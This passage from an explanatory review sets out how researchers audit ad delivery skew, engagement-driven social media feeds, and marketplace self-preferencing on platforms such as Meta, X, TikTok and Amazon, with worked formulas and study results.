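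They also tested three for-profit colleges that had faced legal action over deceptive marketing. In one trial, Black users made up 52 percent of the audience for DeVry University's ad and 44 percent for Colorado State's. The difference was significant for two of the three pairs. A college could therefore target its ads evenly and still reach a disproportionate number of Black users. As in the job audit, the design can't rule out real differences in interest or in how well people know each college.

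### What happens when Meta corrects the skew?

By the time of the education audit, Meta had changed how it delivered some other ads. In 2022 it settled a Justice Department case about discrimination in housing ads and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The system watches an ad's impressions, meaning each time someone sees it. It compares every group's share of those impressions with the group's share of all ad impressions that people in the target audience received in the past 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

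variance = ½ × Σ |share of all recent impressions − share of this ad's impressions|.

If men and women each received half of the recent impressions but this ad went 40 percent to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match that split. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement required the variance to be no more than 10 percent for gender in 91.7 percent of ads, and for race in 81 percent. The system meets these targets by applying a multiplier that raises or lowers the ad's bid while the ad is running.

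In their 2025 evaluation, Imana, Shen and colleagues switched the system on and off by changing an ad's label, since Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing. They took six ads unrelated to housing, including ads for a hair product, golf and insurance, and ran each with and without the label. They made 36 such comparisons, half for race and half for gender, with a budget of $20 per ad.

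The racial variance was above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons without the label. With the label, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. There was less gender variance to correct, since it was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 cases without the label. The researchers couldn't see the shares Meta aimed for, so they estimated them from the average audience of the labeled ads. This is somewhat circular, because the labeled ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the estimates closely matched the make-up of the accounts Meta had found for the researchers' lists, which supports them.

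On average, the correction also reduced the labeled ads' reach by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. In four of Imana and colleagues' six comparisons for the hair product, the labeled ads reached fewer people in both groups. The researchers ran the labeled and unlabeled copies on separate random audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so rival bids may have differed slightly between them.

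The settlement's measure allows this because it counts impressions, not people. If an ad reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, men and women receive equal shares of the impressions. If their shares were also equal before, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men saw the apartment ad. The measure also weights every ad equally, whatever its size, so Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving out the largest 19 percent of ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. The researchers don't claim that Meta does this, only that the settlement would permit it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the nonprofit Upturn, adds that the system doesn't account for disability, national origin, or combinations such as race and gender.

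Meta has voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit. To test this, the researchers ran the hair product ad with different labels. Black users received 60 to 65 percent of impressions when the ad had no label, 43 to 44 percent when it was labeled as housing, and 55 to 60 percent when it was labeled as employment or credit. The voluntary version therefore seems to change who sees the ad much less than the housing version does, though the researchers tested it with only one ad.

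These experiments resemble withdrawing the sister product in the earlier pricing example, because the label switches one known part of the system on or off. Meta has disclosed that this part acts on the bid, so an outsider can attribute the change in the audience to the bid term. But the outsider can't see the multiplier, and Meta doesn't tell advertisers how it affected their costs.

### Viewers whose gender the platform doesn't know

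Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. The higher cost therefore came from how Meta chose to correct the skew, not from correcting it.

Dividing the budget is harder when the platform doesn't know who belongs to which group. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. Google labels each user male, female or unknown, so an advertiser who targets men and women separately will miss everyone labeled unknown. Earlier research suggests that people with low incomes and nonbinary people are more likely to have that label.

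The agency ran two campaigns for 31 weeks that differed only in their bidding instructions. In the first, it told Google to maximize clicks, and 55 percent of impressions among users with a known gender went to men. In the second, it told Google to aim for conversions, which here meant a second click on the agency's site, and 48.6 percent went to men. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, so favoring them would have served its objective. Women were slightly more likely to convert in the second, but that campaign showed no consistent skew toward them from week to week. Corpus and Koenecke say they can't isolate the cause of the skew.

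They then split the budget for six weeks, sometimes adding users of unknown gender to the men's campaign and sometimes to the women's. In the campaign for clicks, men's share of spending fell from 56.3 to 53.2 percent when the targeting included unknown users, and to 49.9 percent when it excluded them. Men's share of impressions fell less, from 55 percent to 54.7 percent with unknown users and 52.2 percent without them, because women cost more to reach. The drop to 54.7 percent is so small that it may not be real. Including unknown users was cheaper than targeting only men and women, but more expensive than not targeting by gender.

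Missing labels also make skew harder to measure. Suppose an ad has 1,000 impressions, of which 385 go to men, 315 to women and 300 to people of unknown gender. Men account for 55 percent of the impressions with a known gender, but their share of all impressions is only partially identified and could be anywhere from 38.5 to 68.5 percent. Corpus and Koenecke narrowed the range by assuming various plausible gender ratios among the unknown users. Under most of these ratios, the split campaigns still had less skew than the originals.

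### The same pattern in Meta's own data

Outside audits cover a few dozen or a few hundred ads, which auditors often choose because they expect skew. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, used Meta's internal records to examine tests that ordinary advertisers ran. Moakler and two co-authors are regular Meta employees who own stock in the company. Burtch, a professor at Boston University, works for Meta eight hours a week. The fifth author, Brett Gordon of Northwestern University, also holds a position with Amazon.

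The study covers two kinds of test that Meta offers. In a Lift test, Meta randomly divides users into a group that can see the ad and a group that can't. Both groups go through the same auction, but when the ad wins in the second group, Meta shows the runner-up instead. In an A/B test, Meta randomly divides users between two versions of a campaign, then chooses which users in each group see that group's version. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but the people who see one version may still differ from those who see the other.

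Burtch and colleagues compared the groups on 86 characteristics, including gender, age, and 72 numbers that outsiders can't see and that Meta's software uses to summarize a user's behavior. For each characteristic, they divided the difference between the groups' averages by the characteristic's typical spread and treated a result above 0.2 as meaningful. For gender, 0.2 is roughly the difference between an audience that is 50 percent men and one that is 60 percent men. If there were no real differences, about 5 percent of comparisons would still be statistically significant by chance.

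| Tests | Statistically significant comparisons | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,204 Lift tests | 5% | 0.16% |
| 181,890 A/B tests | 25% | 22% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, objective of conversions | 32% | 14.4% |
| 612 A/B tests with matching settings, objective of awareness | 18% | 5.1% |
| 3 A/B tests with the strictest settings | about 5% | 0% |

The figure for all A/B tests overstates the platform's role, because many advertisers deliberately gave their two versions different audiences or budgets. Differences were still common in the rows with matching settings, which are closer to what outside auditors measure. These differences were larger when the advertiser wanted conversions than when it wanted awareness (which includes reach). This agrees with what Imana and colleagues found on Facebook in 2021 with three pairs of job ads.

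With the strictest settings, both versions had the same awareness objective, audience, budget and bidding, and one still image each, and people saw them about once. The differences disappeared under these conditions, and 17 further tests that met them gave similar results. But the advertisers' two images may have appealed to much the same people. Ali and colleagues used images they expected to appeal to different people, and found skew even with reach as the objective. Burtch and colleagues themselves warn that no settings guarantee equal audiences.

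They call the differences "intentional" rather than a flaw, because an advertiser wants to know how each version will perform with the audience Meta would find for it. On this account, Meta intends its software to look for the people most likely to respond to each ad, which doesn't imply that anyone at Meta wanted lumber ads to go to men. The study confirms the outside auditors' main finding on a far larger scale but leaves its interpretation open. It also doesn't examine job or housing ads separately, or whether the predictions behind the differences were accurate.

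### What stays hidden in the formula

Together, the experiments test every term in the auction formula, but only through its effect on who sees an ad. Changing the budget or adding a housing label affects the bid. Changing the picture affects the estimated action rate, the quality score or both. Changing the objective alters which action the software predicts.

An auditor would need to know the scores of competing ads to work out how much each term counts. Suppose her ad starts to win auctions for a certain kind of user when she raises her bid to $5, and she knows that the best rival ad has a total value of 0.10. Her ad could have an estimated action rate of 2 percent and a quality score of zero (5 × 0.02 = 0.10), or a rate of 1 percent and a quality score of 0.05 (5 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.10). If the rival's value rose to 0.15, she would have to bid $7.50 in the first case and $10 in the second,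 so she could tell them apart. But Meta doesn't show advertisers their rivals' scores, and she can't control those scores.

The cause of a skew is just as hard to pin down. Suppose three different systems might deliver a job ad with a bid of $5 and a quality score of zero. The first wrongly predicts that women have a 1 percent chance of clicking, when men and women both have a 2 percent chance. The second correctly predicts 2 percent for both, but its code halves women's scores. In the third case, women really do have a 1 percent chance, and the system predicts it correctly. All three give the ad a total value of 0.10 for men and 0.05 for women, so it reaches the same people. But the first system needs better predictions, and the second needs different code. The third already does what its developers intended, so balancing its audience would take an additional rule like Meta's variance system.

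Meta reports click rates by gender, but they can't settle which explanation is right. Equal click rates among the women and men who saw the ad would not be good evidence against the third explanation, because the software selects people it expects to click, and they are not typical of their group. Women whose scores are too low would see the ad only if they were unusually likely to click, so their click rate would overstate the interest of women in general. Click rates also couldn't separate the first two systems, because both give every user the same score.

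An advertiser can learn a little more by changing the campaign's objective. If the skew came only from wrong predictions of conversions, it should disappear when the advertiser chooses reach instead. On Facebook it shrank but remained, so something else contributed. That could be a rule that favors one group, or it could be the quality score, which may include predictions of its own. To tell which, an auditor would need both the scores themselves and the reactions of people chosen at random to see the ad. Imana and colleagues have proposed that platforms share the scores with auditors in a form that protects privacy.

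## Do feed audits show that social media ranks for engagement?

Platforms rank ordinary posts with predictions much like those in Meta's ad auction, but without a bid. Critics often say that the resulting feeds maximize engagement. As a formula, the claim is that the software gives post *i* the following score for user *u* and shows the highest-scoring posts first:

score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*u*, *i*).

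Each *P* is the predicted probability of a reaction and each *w* is its weight, as in the earlier example of posts A and B. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues report that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweets, replies and staying on a post for at least two minutes. They also cite a 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether she would like or comment on it.

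A company could add other terms to the score:

*aV*(*u*, *i*) + *bL*(*i*) + *cR*(*u*, *i*).

Here *V* is how much the user would say she wants to see the post, *L* is 1 if the post comes from a favored political side and 0 otherwise, and *R* is the advertising revenue from showing it. If a feed ranks only for engagement, *a*, *b* and *c* are zero. People often react to posts they are glad to see, so to test this an auditor has to find posts that score high on one term and low on another.

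| The feed ranks for | Evidence in favor | What else could explain that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Posts that draw more reactions rank higher even if users say they don't want them | Ranking for satisfaction with poor predictions |
| Satisfaction | Posts that users say they want rank higher even if they draw fewer reactions | Ranking for return visits, which satisfied users make more often |
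| A political slant | Posts from one side rank higher than equally engaging posts from the other | Predictions that overestimate reactions to one side |
| Advertising revenue | Of two posts that hold users equally long, the one that earns more ranks higher | Ranking for clicks that happen to be profitable |

Advertising revenue is the hardest to separate from engagement. If the company earns a fixed amount per minute of viewing, then raising *c* has the same effect as giving viewing time a larger weight, and an auditor couldn't distinguish the two from any record of the feed. The auditor would need posts that earn different amounts per minute, perhaps because some make people more likely to shop, along with records of the ads and their prices. Milli and colleagues collected no ads, so their audit can't test this explanation.

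### The same users, two feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, which is what Twitter's chronological feed would have shown. Participants then read all the posts in random order and, for each one, judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

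The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than those in the other feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Because the two feeds were for the same person at the same moment, these differences can't be explained simply by angry people following angry accounts. After reading the algorithm's selection, participants felt worse about their political opponents. They also felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected the selection to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back.

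Participants rated the algorithm's posts 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its political posts 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's randomized experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Auditors need this kind of disagreement between engagement and satisfaction to tell which one a feed optimizes. A feed that ranked accurately for satisfaction would include a political post only if the user was likely to want it, so its political posts should have rated higher than those in the chronological feed. Their lower ratings suggest that the algorithm was effectively optimizing for engagement rather than satisfaction.

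Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks for satisfaction by choosing the ten posts each participant most wanted from the roughly twenty in the survey. These posts were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that ranks for what users want can therefore still be hostile. The simulation could choose only from posts in the two existing feeds, while a platform has many more available.

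### Why people keep reading posts they don't want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a feed can differ from what users say they want even if the company's only goal is to make them happy. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the company doesn't care about users' wishes. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

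In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what she really wants. Each post is worth *v* to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth *W* to her if spent on something else. After each post, she still wants more with probability *q*. Otherwise she has had enough and gains nothing from further posts. But with probability *p*, a post appeals to her impulsive side, and she scrolls on to the next one whether or not she has had enough.

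On average, she reads 1/(1 − *q*) posts while she still wants more and another *p*/(1 − *p*) after she has had enough. Her net benefit from a visit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5. She reads 10 posts she wants and 1 she doesn't, for a net benefit of 9. If the platform finds better posts, so that she wants 18 of them, her average visit grows from 11 posts to 19 and her benefit rises to 17. If the platform instead finds more compulsive posts, which raise *p* to 0.9, her visit also grows to 19 posts, but 9 of them are unwanted and her benefit falls to 1. A platform that measures only the length of visits would rate the two changes equally. If *p* rises further to 0.92, her average visit lasts 21.5 posts and leaves her worse off than not visiting. Her reflective side decides whether to open the app, so she quits just after her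 engagement peaks.

The gap that Milli and colleagues measured is therefore evidence of what Twitter's software maximized, but only weak evidence of the company's business goal. A company that wanted satisfied users could have made the mistake in this model by coding engagement as a stand-in for satisfaction. Even the evidence about the software is inconclusive. Platforms rarely observe what users say they want, so software coded to maximize satisfaction might have to predict it mostly from clicks, and would then show many of the same unwanted posts. Survey answers can also mislead, since people may say they want less political anger because they think they should.

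### Does the default feed get the most engagement?

If a feed maximizes engagement, replacing it with another should reduce engagement. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this without the company's cooperation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching the other way lowered the index by 0.06, a change small enough to be due to chance.

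Posts in the algorithmic feed also averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. This fits the engagement formula, but the comparison is partly circular because a post that the algorithm shows to many people has more chances to collect likes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would reduce engagement on average but increase it in about a third of months.

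A feed that ranked for satisfaction would probably also get more engagement than a chronological feed, so beating a chronological feed is weak evidence that a platform ranks for engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared the default feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension rearranged what participants saw on their computers. Some alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Others replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes or that a language model predicted supporters of both parties would value, or added news from a range of outlets. The study included 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the default feeds.

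On average, the alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms may be able to make their feeds more profitable without harming society. The result for X is evidence against the claim that its default feed maximized viewing time. But the extension changed all three sites at once, so some participants may have shifted time to X because they liked the new Facebook and Reddit feeds less. Changing one site at a time would show whether that happened.

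Even if the increase is real, X's developers may still have coded the feed for engagement. A weighted sum that emphasizes replies can favor different posts from one that emphasizes time, and inaccurate predictions can keep a feed from maximizing any objective. The alternatives also did not clearly improve satisfaction. People who received them reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, although they also became slightly less hostile to the other party.

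### What does a "Not Interested" button reveal?

TikTok relies heavily on how long people watch, but it also lets them mark a video as "Not Interested". When a user watches a video to the end and then presses the button, the two signals conflict, and an auditor can observe which has more effect. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this with cloned accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They recorded the messages the TikTok app sends about what an account has watched, then sent the same messages from new accounts. Four clones of one account received about as many cooking videos as the original, so the copying had worked.

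The original accounts searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. They then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on their topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each made up 44.5 percent of the feed, and fitness 38 percent. For accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5 percent and the other two topics 1.5 percent each.

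In a test with clones of a cooking account, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the next 200 videos for clones that kept watching cooking videos, 16 percent for those that skipped every video, and 4.75 percent for those that watched the cooking videos but then marked them "Not Interested." The last figure was about the same as for accounts with no interest in cooking. In 15 further runs across the three topics, marking videos "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping them in 10 and about equally well in the other 5.

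If TikTok had shown more of whatever each account watched, the clones that watched cooking videos to the end would have seen more of them. Pressing the button clearly outweighed watching, but that doesn't show that the feed ranks for satisfaction. The score may include a negative weight for the predicted probability that a user will press the button. A separate rule may remove similar videos for a time. Or the software may treat a press as a sign that the user will soon close the app, in which case showing fewer similar videos also serves engagement.

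Kaplan and colleagues then had some of the clones start watching their topic again, without pressing the button. In 11 of 15 runs, clones that had skipped videos and now resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than those that kept skipping. Among clones that had used the button, this happened in only 5 of 15. The researchers call this a relapse, but a user who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed her mind, and a feed that ranked for satisfaction would also show her more of them. The number may be lower after using the button because its effect lasts, or because these clones saw too few cooking videos to show renewed interest.

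A better test of the objective would use people who want to avoid a topic but can't resist watching it, and ask them later whether they were glad to have seen each video. If the feed brought the topic back for people who regretted watching it, that would be evidence that it ranks for engagement. Kaplan and colleagues caution that their accounts behaved more consistently than real users do. The button is also hard to find, behind a long press or inside the sharing menu, so many users may never use it.

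### 1,120 AI agents on X

TikTok responded to what the accounts did, but platforms may also respond to who a user appears to be. Morosini and colleagues tested this on X with accounts run by the language model GPT-4o. They used data from the US Census and the Pew Research Center to write 14 personas, each combining an age, gender, location, race, level of education and political outlook. For each post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona's instructions never changed, so all 80 of its accounts followed the same rule for reacting to posts.

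The researchers gave 20 of each persona's X accounts the persona's own traits. The other 60 differed in one trait, with 20 each for age, gender and location. The researchers changed age through the account's birth date, gender through the display name and location through the IP address. They then subtracted a given kind of post's share of the chronological feed from its share of the algorithmic feed, and estimated for each persona how changing one trait altered that difference.

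The agents used both feeds every day and saw more than 200,000 posts in total. Morosini and colleagues first compared the two feeds without regard to the changed traits. The percentages in the last three columns are relative, so the 23.3 percent rise in right-leaning posts means their share grew from 14.9 to about 18.4 percent.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in algorithmic feed | Change for left-leaning personas | Change for right-leaning personas |
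|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

Three of the decreases could be due to chance, but the drop of 17 percent in left-leaning posts for right-leaning personas probably isn't. Ranking by an engagement score could explain the large increase in toxic posts for left-leaning personas if those agents often opened the replies to posts that offended them. The logs of every agent's actions could help test this.

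Age, gender and location made little difference on average. Of 18 average effects, two were statistically significant, and neither remained so after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But the averages may hide effects that cancel out. Of 252 separate estimates for personas, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and combined tests found some effect on every kind of post. Morosini and colleagues treat the separate estimates as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. Ranking for engagement could produce either result, because software that predicts reactions may use a person's age when it helps and give it little weight once it has data on that person's behavior.

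All of these data come from November 5 to 28, 2024, before X replaced its ranking system, so they don't describe the current feed. The accounts were also new, and the period began on the day of a presidential election.

### Where does a political tilt come from?

The algorithm showed more right-leaning posts to personas of both kinds. Morosini and colleagues consider this consistent with a general boost for such posts, rather than a system that gives people more of what they agree with. A political term in the score, like *bL*, would produce this pattern. So would a larger supply of right-leaning posts, since the algorithmic feed also draws on accounts that a user doesn't follow. Stronger reactions to right-leaning posts could produce it too. If users reply to 3 percent of right-leaning posts and 2 percent of left-leaning ones, a feed that ranks only by predicted replies scores the right-leaning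 posts 1.5 times as high. A feed that multiplies the scores of right-leaning posts by 1.5 would produce the same order if users replied to both equally often.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalyzes the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues collected, matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. The algorithm raised the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of other accounts. This difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had replied to it or retweeted it. This suggests the algorithm did not favor right-leaning accounts for their politics. But if Musk's attention raised an account's visibility and he gave it mostly to right-leaning accounts, controlling for it removes part of the political tilt an auditor may want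 to measure. Musk's own account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the algorithmic feeds of 179.

Gauthier and colleagues found a conservative tilt on X a few months later. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 percent of the chronological feed to 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32 to 33 percent. But the share of posts from news organizations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent, with large drops for both liberal and conservative outlets, and activists on both sides gained. A simple rule in favor of conservatives would not reduce the share of posts from conservative news outlets. An engagement score would explain the pattern better if people react more to activists than to news, though the score could also include a small political term.

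The algorithm influences whom people follow, so it also affects their chronological feeds, which makes those feeds a biased baseline. When Gauthier and colleagues switched users to the algorithm, those users became more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in those of similar users who had never switched. Comparing the two feeds at a single moment can therefore understate how much the algorithm has changed what people see. The change in whom users follow may also explain why seven weeks with the algorithm shifted political opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right, while turning it off did not shift them back.

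TikTok's political tilt seems to have changed direction. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, using a language model to choose which videos each would watch and like. Accounts interested in American politics gradually saw more videos opposed to the political right, whereas earlier audits, some from the 2024 election, had found that TikTok favored right-leaning content. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may be responsible. Changes in the supply of videos, in users' reactions or in the algorithm could explain the reversal, but a permanent political term in the ranking score could not. On vaccines and climate change, the feed moved accounts toward neutral videos, which could be explained by a rule against misinformation or by a shortage of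 videos on those topics.

Public view counts are even harder to interpret. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour in April 2026. When they treated each hourly count as an independent observation, one side of a dispute appeared to get fewer views per follower, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But repeated counts of the same video are not independent, and the difference disappeared when they compared accounts instead. When they shuffled the political labels among the accounts at random, the hourly analysis still produced a significant difference 95 percent of the time.

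The account comparison covers only 31 accounts that post about Donald Trump and 25 that post about Israel and Palestine, so it can rule out only large differences in views. Accounts critical of Trump or supportive of Palestinians received more likes, shares and saves per view than accounts on the opposing side. If TikTok ranked simply by those reactions, their videos should also have received more views. TikTok may have demoted the videos mildly, viewers may have watched them for less time, or TikTok may have shown them mainly to sympathetic people, who react more. Ibrahim and Girmay note that only the platform's own logs could separate demotion from audience behavior.

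Some designs can at least separate supply from ranking. An auditor can limit both the algorithmic and the chronological feed to posts from followed accounts, so that both draw on the same pool. A ranking change with a known date also helps, because the supply of posts is unlikely to change overnight. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines a January 2018 update that made posts from Pages, the accounts of publishers and other organizations, less prominent. The share of political posts in users' feeds immediately changed by a large amount, but the number of political posts barely changed, so the update must have changed how many other posts people saw. An auditor who measured only the political share would have missed this.

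To tell whether a platform's ranking favors one political side directly or only through users' reactions, an auditor needs to know how people react to posts that the algorithm did not choose for them. A browser extension like the one Stray and colleagues used could insert left- and right-leaning posts at random and record the replies, likes and viewing time. The auditor could then check whether the platform ranks right-leaning posts above left-leaning ones that draw the same reactions. The auditor could also have one cloned account watch only left-leaning videos and another watch only right-leaning ones, to test whether the feed responds equally to both. As with ads, any remaining difference could still come from errors in the platform's predictions of users' reactions, and the auditor would need the predicted probabilities to rule that out.

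## Can an audit show that a marketplace ranks products for its own profit?

An online marketplace orders products much as a social media feed orders posts, but it also earns money from each sale, and more from some products than from others. Critics suspect that this influences the order. As a formula, their hypothesis is that the software gives product *j* the score

score(*j*) = *V*(*j*) + *bM*(*j*),

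where *V* is the product's expected value to the shopper, *M* is the profit that the marketplace expects from showing it, and *b* is greater than zero. If *b* is zero, the marketplace ranks only for its shoppers.

Outsiders rarely know *M*, so most audits ask a narrower question: does the marketplace favor products of its own? Regulators call this self-preferencing. Most audits have examined Amazon, which sells house brands such as Amazon Basics alongside independent brands. The US Federal Trade Commission accuses it of ranking its own products first, according to The Markup's *Amazon ranks its own products first FTC lawsuit says* (2023). Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, write the score as

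score(*j*) = *κ*₁ ln(price) + *κ*₂ × appeal + *ψ* × own.

Here "appeal" is how much shoppers want the product at its price, regardless of its position on the page. "Own" is 1 for the marketplace's own products and 0 for all others. The price term favors products that bring in more revenue per sale. If *ψ* is positive, the marketplace ranks its own products higher than the interests of shoppers and sellers would justify.

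### Two tests for favoritism

Reimers and Waldfogel compare two ways to detect *ψ*, a marketplace's bias toward its own products. The rank test checks whether the marketplace's own products rank higher than others with the same visible characteristics, such as price and star rating. The sales test compares the sales of products in the same position. If the marketplace's own products sell worse than rivals' products, the marketplace has probably ranked its own too high.

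Suppose a marketplace ranks products only by how many shoppers buy and keep them. Its own water bottle and a rival's both cost $20 and have 4.5 stars, but its own arrives tomorrow and the rival's takes five days. In the top position, 6 in 100 shoppers would buy the marketplace's bottle and 4 in 100 would buy the rival's, so the marketplace's bottle ranks first. An auditor who can't see delivery times would conclude from the rank test that the marketplace favors its own bottle. For the sales test, she looks at other searches where an independent product ranks first and finds that about 6 in 100 shoppers buy those too. Sales reflect delivery speed even though she never measures it, so she correctly concludes that there is no favoritism.

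Return rates can mislead her in the opposite way. Suppose a house lunch box and a rival's look equally good and rank first equally often, so the rank test shows nothing unusual. When the house box is first, 6 in 100 shoppers buy it and all of them keep it. When the rival's box is first, 8 in 100 buy it, but a quarter of them return it. Both leave 6 satisfied customers, so they deserve the same rank. But the house box sells 25 percent less, so an auditor without return records would wrongly conclude from the sales test that the marketplace favors it.

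Reimers and Waldfogel simulated markets in which they knew the true bias and hid one relevant characteristic from the auditor. The rank test was right in 78 percent of cases and the sales test in 98 percent. When there was no bias, the rank test found none only 13 percent of the time. But the simulated platform ranked by expected sales, and the sales test also measured sales, so nothing like the lunch box problem could arise. In *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt (2026) also favors tests based on outcomes where researchers can estimate how products would have done under a different ranking.

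The two tests also disagreed on real data.

| Ranking | Group that the platform might treat differently | Rank test | Sales test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's daily Kindle deals, 2022 | Books that Amazon publishes | About 5 positions too high | About 43 positions too high |
| Expedia hotel searches, 2013 | Chain hotels | Less than 1 position too low | About 2 positions too low |
| Spotify's lists of new songs, 2017 | Songs from major record labels | About 1 position too high | About 4 positions too low |

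Observers suspected favoritism because the record labels own part of Spotify. On average, major-label songs ranked higher than similar songs, but they also drew more streams than other songs in the same position. The sales test may exaggerate this difference in streams, because a hit in first place can get far more streams than it needed to come first.

For the Kindle deals, Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated the whole score used to rank books. They estimated that Amazon gave a book's appeal more weight than its price and added a bonus for its own books worth about 24 positions on a list of about 50. Without the bonus, the ranking would have given shoppers 98.9 percent of the greatest benefit any ranking could, and the bonus reduced that benefit by 3.3 percent. On these estimates, the ranking mainly optimized for readers' benefit, with a preference for Amazon's own books. But the sales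 figures are also estimates and may not separate purchases from subscribers' borrowing, which matters because almost all of Amazon's own books are available to subscribers. Reimers and Waldfogel present the results as an illustration of their method.

### Amazon's search results

The best-known audit of Amazon's search results is The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021). In January 2021, the news organization ran thousands of popular searches and analyzed the 3,492 that returned at least one Amazon brand or Amazon exclusive on the first page. These products filled 5.8 percent of all places but 19.5 percent of the top ones. Competing brands filled 76.9 percent of all places and 20.8 percent of the top ones, and paid placements made up the rest.

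The Markup then trained a model to predict which of the first two unpaid products ranked higher. The model used seven pieces of information, including star ratings, the number of reviews, whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive, and a random number that served as a control. It predicted correctly 73.2 percent of the time with all seven, but only 63.5 percent of the time when the reporters removed the information about Amazon brands and exclusives. The reporters had limited data on clicks and none on sales or returns, and they left out price because package sizes varied.

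Amazon replied that it does not favor its brands in search, and that listings labeled "featured from our brands" are "merchandising placements", not search results. Those listings appear in the same grid as the search results. About 84 percent of the Amazon products in top places had this label, and without them Amazon's share of top places would have been about 3 percent. Most of the pattern could therefore come from a rule that reserves a slot for house brands, with no bonus in the ranking score, though the effect is the same for an independent seller who loses the top place.

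*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) studied the search results that real customers saw. In 2022, 184 people installed a browser extension that recorded 3,019 searches with 228,281 results. Amazon brands ranked 6.2 positions higher than other products in the same search. Controlling for price, ratings, delivery speed and other visible features reduced the gap to 3.8 positions, about 60 percent of the advantage that paid placements had. Well-known independent brands had no clear advantage, so brand recognition alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Farronato and colleagues caution that click and purchase rates, which they couldn't see, might justify it.

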